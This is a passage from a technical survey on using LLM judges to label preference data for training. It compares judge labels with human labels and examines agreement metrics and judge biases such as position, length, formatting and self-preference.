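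Raters preferred the policy trained on judge labels to the starting model 71% of the time on summarization, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the judge-trained one 50% of the time on summarization and 52% on helpfulness. They found 88% of the judge-trained policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy and 64% for the starting model. After adjusting for length, the two policies were still close on summarization and helpfulness, and the judge-trained one was still ahead on harmlessness.

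This is the best evidence that judge labels can replace human ones, because no LLM judge produced the final scores. But summarization may have been too easy a task to reveal the difference between good labels and mediocre ones. With the small PaLM 2 XS as the judge, the policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% with the larger judge. After adjustment for length, both win rates were 59%.

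On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted new human preferences 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on judge labels, yet raters liked the two policies equally. If an 8.2-point gap in accuracy has no visible effect on the policy, a tie between policies is weak evidence that the labels are equally good.

The researchers also trained a reward model on both sets of labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. They estimated that a label costs $0.06 from GPT-4, with two verdicts per pair, and $0.67 from a person. Each verdict in Banerjee and colleagues' summarization data cost about a fiftieth as much as one GPT-4 verdict, but it came from a smaller model.

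In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of abilities. They used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model separately on each of 14 preference datasets, then averaged each resulting model's scores over 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. Before this training, the model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
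| UltraFeedback | Model | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | Model | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website users | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The two top-ranked datasets have judge labels, but their prompts and responses also differ from those in the other datasets. The two versions of AlpacaFarm come closest to a fair comparison, and their scores are only 0.7 points apart, although the GPT-4 version has twice as many pairs. The labelling method also seems to matter. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer both have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, which Ivison and colleagues averaged. HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs.

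Training on UltraFeedback improved truthfulness the most, from 56.6 to 69.3, followed by instruction-following, from 44.2 to 52.8. A language model judges part of the instruction-following score, so some of that gain could again come from the judge and the labeling model sharing the same tastes. Reasoning also rose, from 47.8 to 50.9, on benchmarks with known answers. Preference training mostly changes how a model responds, whoever supplies the labels, and none of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point.

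### Sending hard comparisons to people

A developer can also have a judge label most pairs and have people label those the judge is likely to get wrong. Lambert cites two papers from 2025 as evidence that this works best on broad evaluations. In one, *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues trained a system to route each pair to a person or a model.

The other paper uses a reward model to find the doubtful labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having GPT-4o label every pair and training a reward model on the result. For each pair they then compute the margin

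$$\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

which is the reward model's score for the response that GPT-4o chose minus its score for the one that GPT-4o rejected. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels and is probably right. A margin near zero or below marks a doubtful label.

The method sorts the pairs by margin, which produces a curve with two sharp bends, and uses the bends to divide the data. It keeps GPT-4o's labels where the margin is high and reverses them without human review where the margin is strongly negative. People label a batch of pairs starting from the edge of the strongly negative region, where the reward model's scores contradict GPT-4o's labels less strongly.

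The next reward model trains on the high-margin judge labels and on the human labels, which are repeated four times so that the more numerous judge labels don't outweigh them. Many pairs with uncertain labels are left out at first. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

People labelled only 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR. The reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs rose to 89.6%, from 74.7% when it was trained on GPT-4o's labels alone. In a smaller experiment without any human labels, five rounds raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without the repetition and filtering gave almost the same accuracy, 75.8%.

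The policies were small, with three billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different developer than the labelling judge, compared their responses with those of a fine-tuned starting model:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen by margin | 58.1% | 62.3% |
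| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The 6–7% in the last row is probably too optimistic. Xu and colleagues considered many of the recorded human labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them, reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as correct. When their method called for a human label, they supplied one from this corrected set. Real annotators would make some of the mistakes that the correction removed. The correction also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which helps a method that relies on one.

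The uncorrected row better represents ordinary human labelling, and in that row GPT-4o comes within two points of people on both datasets. With 4,000 test prompts, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two labellers are hard to tell apart. On HH-RLHF, choosing by margin beat choosing at random by 5.6 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by the choice of test prompts.

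Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, pick pairs by asking other models. Their base model predicts how likely a particular person is to prefer the first response, $p$, and three stronger models make the same prediction, with an average of $\mu$. The score for a pair is the squared error to expect from the base model if the stronger models are right:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

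If the base model gives 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the score is 0.57 and the pair is a good candidate for a human label. If the others also average 0.9, the score is only 0.09. The full method gives extra weight to people whose preferences the base model predicts badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritize.

A policy trained only on true labels predicted preferences better than one trained only on model labels. With true labels for 20% of the pairs, the method closed 75–86% of that gap. Choosing the pairs the base model was least certain about closed 40–49%. The gap was small, since the method beat its nearest rival by at most about half a percentage point in average score. In addition, the "true" labels came from simulated people.

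With this formula, the score stays low when all the models make the same confident mistake, so no person sees the pair. Routing by disagreement or uncertainty therefore finds a judge's individual errors much more easily than the ones it shares with other models. The same concern applies to *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses uncertainty to route items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It cut the cost of general labelling tasks by 78.5% while keeping the error rate within a set limit, but the paper didn't study preference training.

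People and models can also label the same comparison together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares labelling methods on a human-verified set of preferences. On objective tasks, a model alone matched the verified labels 75% of the time, people without model assistance 81%, and a model with human guidance 87%. On subjective tasks, human guidance raised the model's match rate from 63% to 77%, about the same as the 76% for people alone. Adding adaptively retrieved samples to the guidance raised the rate to 93% on objective tasks and 84% on subjective ones, higher than people alone on both.

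### Are human labels noisy and judge labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of noise and little bias, while judge labels have little noise and a lot of bias. If this is right, a model trained on human labels should improve slowly but keep improving as the dataset grows, because random errors tend to cancel out. A model trained on judge labels should improve quickly and then plateau, because adding more labels doesn't remove systematic errors.

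Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness curves have this shape, but judge bias may not be the reason. Their smallest synthetic budget, $100, buys about 9,800 pairs, while the human curve ends at 10,000. The plateau therefore lies almost entirely at dataset sizes they never tested with human data, where performance with human data might level off too. The one human curve that goes further, Qwen's on summarization, rose by only one point between 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. A small generator that keeps writing similar conversations could also cause a plateau, even with an unbiased judge.

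The part of the rule about noise has better support. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, about nine in ten of the judge's repeated verdicts matched its own majority verdict. Xu and colleagues raised the win rate on HH-RLHF from 51.0% to 55.7% by reversing human labels that didn't fit the general pattern, which suggests that many of those labels were mistakes. But some may have been sincere minority opinions, which a reward model can't distinguish from mistakes.

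The weakest part is the claim that human labels have little bias. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes cut Tülu 2's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, another human source, infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, which reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on it made all three models worse, and larger budgets didn't fix the problem. The Google researchers had tried the same dataset in 2023 and found no meaningful improvement with human or judge labels once they corrected for length.

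Bias also depends on what the labels are for. Arena votes may accurately record what the site's visitors enjoy but still be a poor guide to what a developer wants from an assistant. The rule is informal, as Lambert describes it as something heard in early debates about RLAIF and cites no study that measured it. Lambert adds that nobody has mapped the right balance of human and AI feedback across all domains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that human data may give developers finer control over a product's behaviour or a model's personality. That would help explain why large laboratories still pay for it, but nobody has published a test of the idea.

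## How often do judge labels agree with human ones?

In most recent studies, LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, though a few studies find that judges do so clearly less often. Researchers usually cite matching the human agreement rate as evidence that a judge is valid. On some tasks, however, people barely agree among themselves, so that rate is easy to match.

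### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label, including matches that occur by chance. Two labellers who each choose response A nine times in ten, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of items.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two careless labellers, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.82, so κ is 0.

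Banerjee and colleagues give both measures for gpt-oss-20b, the judge that compared their trained models' responses with reference responses.

| Labellers compared | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% (κ 0.58) | 60% (κ 0.21) |
| First person and the judge | 72% (κ 0.43) | 78% (κ 0.56) |
| Second person and the judge | 76% (κ 0.50) | 66% (κ 0.30) |
| The judge and another judge, Qwen3.8-27B | 84% (κ 0.44) | 66% (κ 0.30) |

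On helpfulness, the two judges agreed more often than the two people did, yet their κ was lower. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

This gives a chance agreement of 0.52 for the human labellers and 0.71 for the judges. Two labellers would reach 0.71 by chance if each preferred the trained model about 83% of the time. That rate is plausible here because some trained models beat the reference in more than 80% of comparisons. Out of 100 such comparisons, both judges would prefer the trained model in about 75 and the reference in about 9, and split on the other 16, so when one judge preferred the reference, the other would agree only about half the time.

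However, the people labelled only 50 comparisons, while the judges labelled 2,048 for each of five models, and the judges' figures are averages over those models. With only 50 items, sampling error alone could put the people's κ anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.8. The table therefore doesn't establish that people agree better than judges do. It shows only that the judges' higher raw agreement isn't evidence that judges agree better than people.

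κ also depends on what the labels stand for. Many training pairs contain two responses from the same model in random order, so neither side is a favourite and chance agreement is close to 0.5. In that setting, 84% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.68. A developer can't compare a κ from a lopsided test of finished models directly with one from training pairs.

When nearly all the labels are the same, a judge can agree with humans on most of them without detecting any of the exceptions. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether responses contained faithful descriptions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 102 of 105 responses. But it had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones and κ was 0. A reward based on these labels would not have penalised any of the three.

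### Where the claim that judges match people comes from

The most commonly cited agreement figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first question of each pair, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

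Those percentages exclude ties, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the two answers, so the 85% excludes those comparisons too.

Ties made an even larger difference in the votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures fell to 64%, 53% and 54%, and GPT-4's lead widened. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, shows the same effect among three newer judges, which agreed with one another on 66–76% of comparisons when ties were included and 82–91% when they were excluded.

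The figure that excludes ties overstates agreement for training data. A developer can discard the pairs that the judge calls a tie, but not the ones that people would call a tie, because no one has asked people to label them, so those pairs stay in the dataset with a winner and a loser.

Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when they were most unequal. When both responses in a training pair come from the same policy, 70% is probably the better estimate, although one policy can also write a good response and a bad one.

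People who disagreed with the GPT-4 judge were shown its verdict. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed their own mistake, and others may have deferred to a well-written explanation. Many comparisons may also have had no single right answer.

Even without these complications, a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still be biased. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer and every person finds it 80% of the time, with random mistakes. Two people will then agree on 68% of comparisons. A judge that is right 80% of the time will also agree with a person 68% of the time, whether its mistakes are random or all favour, say, the more confident response. The difference matters in training because one-sided mistakes don't cancel out. A perfect judge would agree with a person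 only 80% of the time, so a very good judge can also have a modest agreement rate.

### Agreement by task and expertise

Several recent studies report both kinds of agreement on harder tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and judges decided whether responses to 101 professional tasks met expert-written criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), they decided whether a response violated a particular rule. *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers literature surveys that AI agents write, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) covers AI-written research reports.

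| Study | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | κ 0.60 | κ 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% (κ 0.71) | 88.9% (κ 0.76) |
| *DeepSurvey* | κ 0.65 | κ 0.70 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |

These judges come close to the human level, including on work that requires expertise, but the results depend on the choice of judge. The *PRBench* figure holds for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. In the last row, the judge's apparent lead over experts comes from just ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

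A judge can also agree with a crowd's average score more closely than the typical crowdworker does. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, about five assessments per response. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at α = 0.583, while the typical crowdworker agreed with the average of the others at 0.320 (α is a chance-corrected measure similar to κ). The researchers read through disagreements between o3 and the crowd and tended to side with o3, perhaps because the workers had little time or knowledge of the subject. These results favour judges over individual crowdworkers, but they provide little evidence of how judges compare with experts.

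Overall agreement can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with the human consensus ranged from κ 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini, and a majority vote of three judges reached 0.74. On individual criteria, the vote's κ ranged from 0.34 for whether the response embellished to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help. A training reward that combined these criteria would be dependable on referrals but weak on embellishment.

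Judges did much worse on a question of taste, where to place an ad in a chatbot's answer. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 human judgments on this for *LLMAdBench*. People compared two versions of an answer that differed only in the ad's position and chose one or declared a tie. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted the human label 44–50% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, whether or not the ad was labeled "sponsored".

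Some of this shortfall comes from noise in individual human preferences, which no judge could predict. But Ai and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on part of the human data, and it correctly predicted new human preferences 51% of the time for labelled ads and 56% for unlabelled ones. It beat all eight judges, which were larger models, and their majority vote, so the human preferences contained a pattern the judges missed. People liked unlabelled ads best late in the answer and labelled ads best after the end. Seven of the eight judges preferred ads after the end in both cases.

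### Clinicians in Rwanda

Judges had their worst result in the most detailed recent comparison with experts, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*). Language models and clinicians answered questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five LLM judges and six other clinicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context.

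The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Combined, the judges met the standard on only one criterion with equal votes and on five with the best weights.

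The pattern of agreement is a clear case of reliability without validity:

| Raters compared | Mean κ |
|---|---|
| The same judge on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, so a second judge's agreement would have been poor evidence that the first was right. Almost every judge gave almost every response a perfect score on the demographic bias criterion, while the clinicians found bias in some responses, so a vote among these judges could not have revealed the problem.

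The clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer. Williams and colleagues treat this as a bias towards human answers, and it was larger than any judge's preference for its own model family. Some of the gap between judges and clinicians may therefore come from the clinicians' bias.

OpenAI's earlier HealthBench study reached a much more favourable conclusion, finding that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it tested. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may explain the difference. HealthBench responses are graded yes or no on criteria specific to each case, such as naming the right dose, while the Rwandan study used the same broad criteria for every question. The two studies also had different clinicians, cases and statistical tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric. It is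 still consistent with the high agreement on narrow criteria in *PRBench* and *EUDAIMONIA*, and gives some support to the prompt-specific rubrics that developers now use for rewards. The judges in the Rwandan study were also 2025 models given simple prompts, without local guidelines or worked examples.

### Agreement across languages

Williams and colleagues repeated the test in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The average gap between judge and clinicians grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma (a medical model from Google), 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but shrank by 0.13 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A judge that works in English may not work in a language with less training text, and the choice of judge matters as much as the language.

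The wider literature is also divided. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and concludes that reliability varies by language. One of them found that agreement between people and judges dropped for Bengali and Odia when the judge scored one response at a time. Another reported a mean κ of about 0.3 across 25 languages, but that figure measures a judge's consistency across languages, not its agreement with people.

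By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that agreement was no worse in low-resource languages than in languages with abundant text. In the low-resource languages, the average score of three judges had a correlation of about 0.8 with the average of three people. Averaging three raters on each side removes a lot of noise, and grammar and translation may need less cultural knowledge than medical advice.

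Of the 33 papers in the review, eight never compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, and three of those eight used it on low-resource languages. Another 23 made the comparison in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages and compared it with human judgments only in English.

### When people have no stable preference

The human label is the standard in all of these figures. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that respondents will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many give a different answer months later. People also form preferences on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

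The same problem appears in two datasets in which people give ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate responses from AI models. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered help. An annotator who saw this exchange three times rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

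Careless clicking could explain some of the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The errors in PluriHarms also didn't average out over many annotators, as random errors would, because the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether removing them also produces a better reward model.

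The objection is weaker for ordinary preference pairs. Someone whose ratings drift on a 100-point scale may still choose the same winner every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The objection applies most to harm, politics and emotional support, where rewording a request can change how people see it.

Agreement with human labels can still serve as a standard if the same people label some items twice. How often they agree with themselves shows how much agreement to expect from a judge, and items they label inconsistently can't be used to evaluate it. Those items still affect training, because a judge will usually give them a firm, repeatable label, and the policy will then learn a preference that people never had.

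### When several answers are defensible

People with clear, stable views can also be recorded as disagreeing with a judge that shares those views. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Most validation studies make raters choose one anyway. Suppose that people and a judge all think a comment could count as toxic or not toxic. If the people pick "not toxic" when forced to choose and the judge picks "toxic", their measured agreement is zero, although they see the comment in the same way.

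Forced choices also discard information that no later analysis can recover. An even split on whether a comment is toxic can mean that half the raters are sure it is and half are sure it isn't, or that the comment is ambiguous and every rater found both answers reasonable and picked one at random.

Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set, instead of choosing only one. In the worst case across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual forced-choice method selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), measured performance on tasks such as filtering toxic content, so the size of the effect on preference training is unknown.

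Response sets take more effort to collect, but a "maybe" or "tie" option, with clear instructions on when to use it, captures much of the same information. Adding raters is another easier improvement. In the earlier version's simulations, filtering decisions based on one rating per item differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items, and going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested.

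A developer could excuse any of a judge's mistakes by saying that both answers are reasonable. The response sets must therefore be collected from people before anyone sees the judge's verdict. The developer can then count a verdict as wrong only if it falls outside the set.

A judge's label can harm training even when people would accept it. If the judge always chooses the longer of two equally acceptable responses, no single label is wrong, but training on thousands of them will teach the policy to write longer responses. A developer therefore also needs to check whether the judge consistently favors one kind of response on pairs where people would accept either.

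## Which systematic errors do judge labels contain?

Judge labels contain two kinds of systematic error. A judge may favour a response for reasons other than quality, such as being read first, being longer, having more formatting or being the judge's own. It can also miss a real change in quality, such as the loss of an important caveat. Newer judges are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but there is less evidence of progress on formatting and self-preference. Small judges still miss most edits that make a scientific claim go beyond its evidence.

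### The order of the responses

To test for position bias, researchers have a judge compare each pair twice and swap the responses the second time. If order made no difference, the response shown first would win half of these comparisons. Position bias is the distance from that half:

$$\text{position bias} = \big|P(\text{first response wins}) - 0.5\big|$$

A position bias of 0.1 means that the first response wins either 60% or 40% of the time. The flip rate is the share of pairs where swapping the order of the responses changes the winner. A judge whose flips favor the first position as often as the second has no position bias but can still have a high flip rate.

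Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine developers. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small, cheap models tended to show the most bias, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) also showed a lot for their size. The researchers had turned off written reasoning for these two and several other models, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason before choosing.

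*Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik's 2026 comparison of nine debiasing strategies, found much less position bias, at most 0.04 in each of its five judges. Only nine of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had bias that low. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Norman and colleagues measured its bias at 0.125. Measured bias therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the test as well as the model, so a developer can't assume that a published figure holds for its own pipeline.

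Flip rates, the share of verdicts that change when the two responses swap order, generally rise on harder comparisons. Across 16 judges, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct verdicts in areas such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell. The overall increase suggests that order often decides the verdict when a judge can't tell which response is better. If so, order would most affect pairs of similar quality, which are common when the model being trained writes both responses.

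Repeating a judgement with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992 because it favoured the same position on every run.

The simplest remedy is to randomize the order of the responses. Some labels will still be wrong, but the errors become noise that doesn't consistently favour one kind of response. A developer can also judge every pair in both orders and discard the pairs whose verdicts flip, which doubles the number of judgments. But *Judging the Judges* reports that judging in both orders significantly hurt the performance of three of the five judges on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following. This may be because a flipped verdict becomes a tie, even when the judge was right the first time.

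### Length and formatting

Longer responses often contain more useful information, so a fair test of length bias compares a response with an expanded version that is no better. On such pairs, Soumik found that Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash favoured the longer version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter version was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one 88–100% of the time, so Claude wasn't simply choosing the shorter text.

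Norman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different test. For existing pairs of answers, they correlated the difference in length with the verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But this test can't separate bias from merit. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, an accurate judge should favour them, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt and warn against concluding that length bias is solved.

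Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. Judges compared a response in markdown (with headings, bullet points, bold text and such) with a version in plain prose, and saw each pair in both orders. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, mostly in favour of markdown. Even the lowest style bias was more than twice the highest position bias in the study.

Whether a judge's preference for bullet points counts as an error depends on the product. Bullet points may help someone reading instructions on a screen, but they are useless in a voice assistant and out of place in a letter of condolence. A judge asked only which response is more helpful may reward them in all three cases.

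Judges may have learned both preferences from people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human preference on open-ended answers may be largely a preference for length, and a model trained on such preferences would learn it. The different signs in Soumik's results also suggest that the cause lies in each model's training, since a cause common to all language models would presumably push them in the same direction.

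### How much debiasing helps

Soumik measured how much each strategy raised a judge's agreement with MT-Bench's labels. The largest gains were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making Claude reason step by step before choosing added 7.3 points. These three gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o had smaller gains that could be due to chance.

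Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combination of strategies called Combined Budget had the highest agreement, 71.0% (κ 0.549), at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same combination reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much. For a developer with millions of pairs to label, the difference in cost matters more than the 1.5-point difference in agreement.

These gains don't show which bias became smaller. Overall agreement can rise because a judge makes fewer random mistakes. A judge could also agree more with the people who voted on MT-Bench while keeping its style bias, if those people liked formatting too.

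*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes two methods for countering individual biases in any judge without further training. In one, the prompt warns the judge about a particular bias, so this method helps only with biases the developer already knows about. In the other, the judge gives a verdict, analyses it for signs of bias and then reconsiders. The test adds a bias to a sample, for example by padding the worse response, and counts how often the judge still chooses the better one.

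### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own responses, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may usually be better than the alternatives, so the model may be right to usually prefer them.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of equal quality. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

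Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer and an equal one from another model, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they gave the same model pairs of equal answers from two other models, picked one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often it chose the target both times. Self-preference is the difference:

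$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}$$

where the two values of $\rho$ are those shares. The baseline is needed because a judge that often flips will seldom choose any answer twice. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.5% | 37.1% | 0.024 |
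| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference, so the usual assumption that judges favour themselves is wrong for about half of these models. A judge that marks its own answers down is also biased, and training on its labels would push a model away from the judge's writing style.

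Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could judge, using pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven models chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. One of the four was Kimi-K2-Thinking, a strong model that should recognize a gap that large. The required single-letter answer may therefore not have suited models that normally reason at length. The self-preference results for those seven models mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than that, and three were in between.

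The method has two weaknesses. First, it relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to judge which answers are equal in quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and the automatic method agreed with their groupings on 79.8% of pairs. That agreement is good, but the remaining errors could favour one model. Second, the baseline doesn't remove the effect of style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that favours bullet points and always uses them will often choose its own answers. In the baseline, the answer with bullet points is the target only about half the time, so the preference cancels out there but not in the judge's own pairs.

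A common explanation of self-preference also involves familiarity rather than a judge recognizing its own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a judge gives higher marks to text it finds probable, and its own writing is among the most probable text it can read. This explanation is incomplete because it predicts that every judge will favour itself, and some do not. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both the style of the responses and the judge's post-training data influence the bias, so some models may have learned to prefer a style other than their own.

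The explanation matters for training because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have their models judge responses that the same models wrote. A judge that wrote both responses can't favour itself over a rival, but it can still favour the response closer to its usual style, and so reward the policy for moving further towards that style. A judge's preference for its own responses over other models' matters more for datasets like UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated both.

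Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. On four models that strongly preferred their own answers, this cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. Most of that came from LongCat, where the bias fell by 69.9%; the other three improved much less. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first didn't reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

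### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where one language model writes the training data for a second, the student, and the first model or a related one then judges the student's responses. They called the resulting bias preference leakage.

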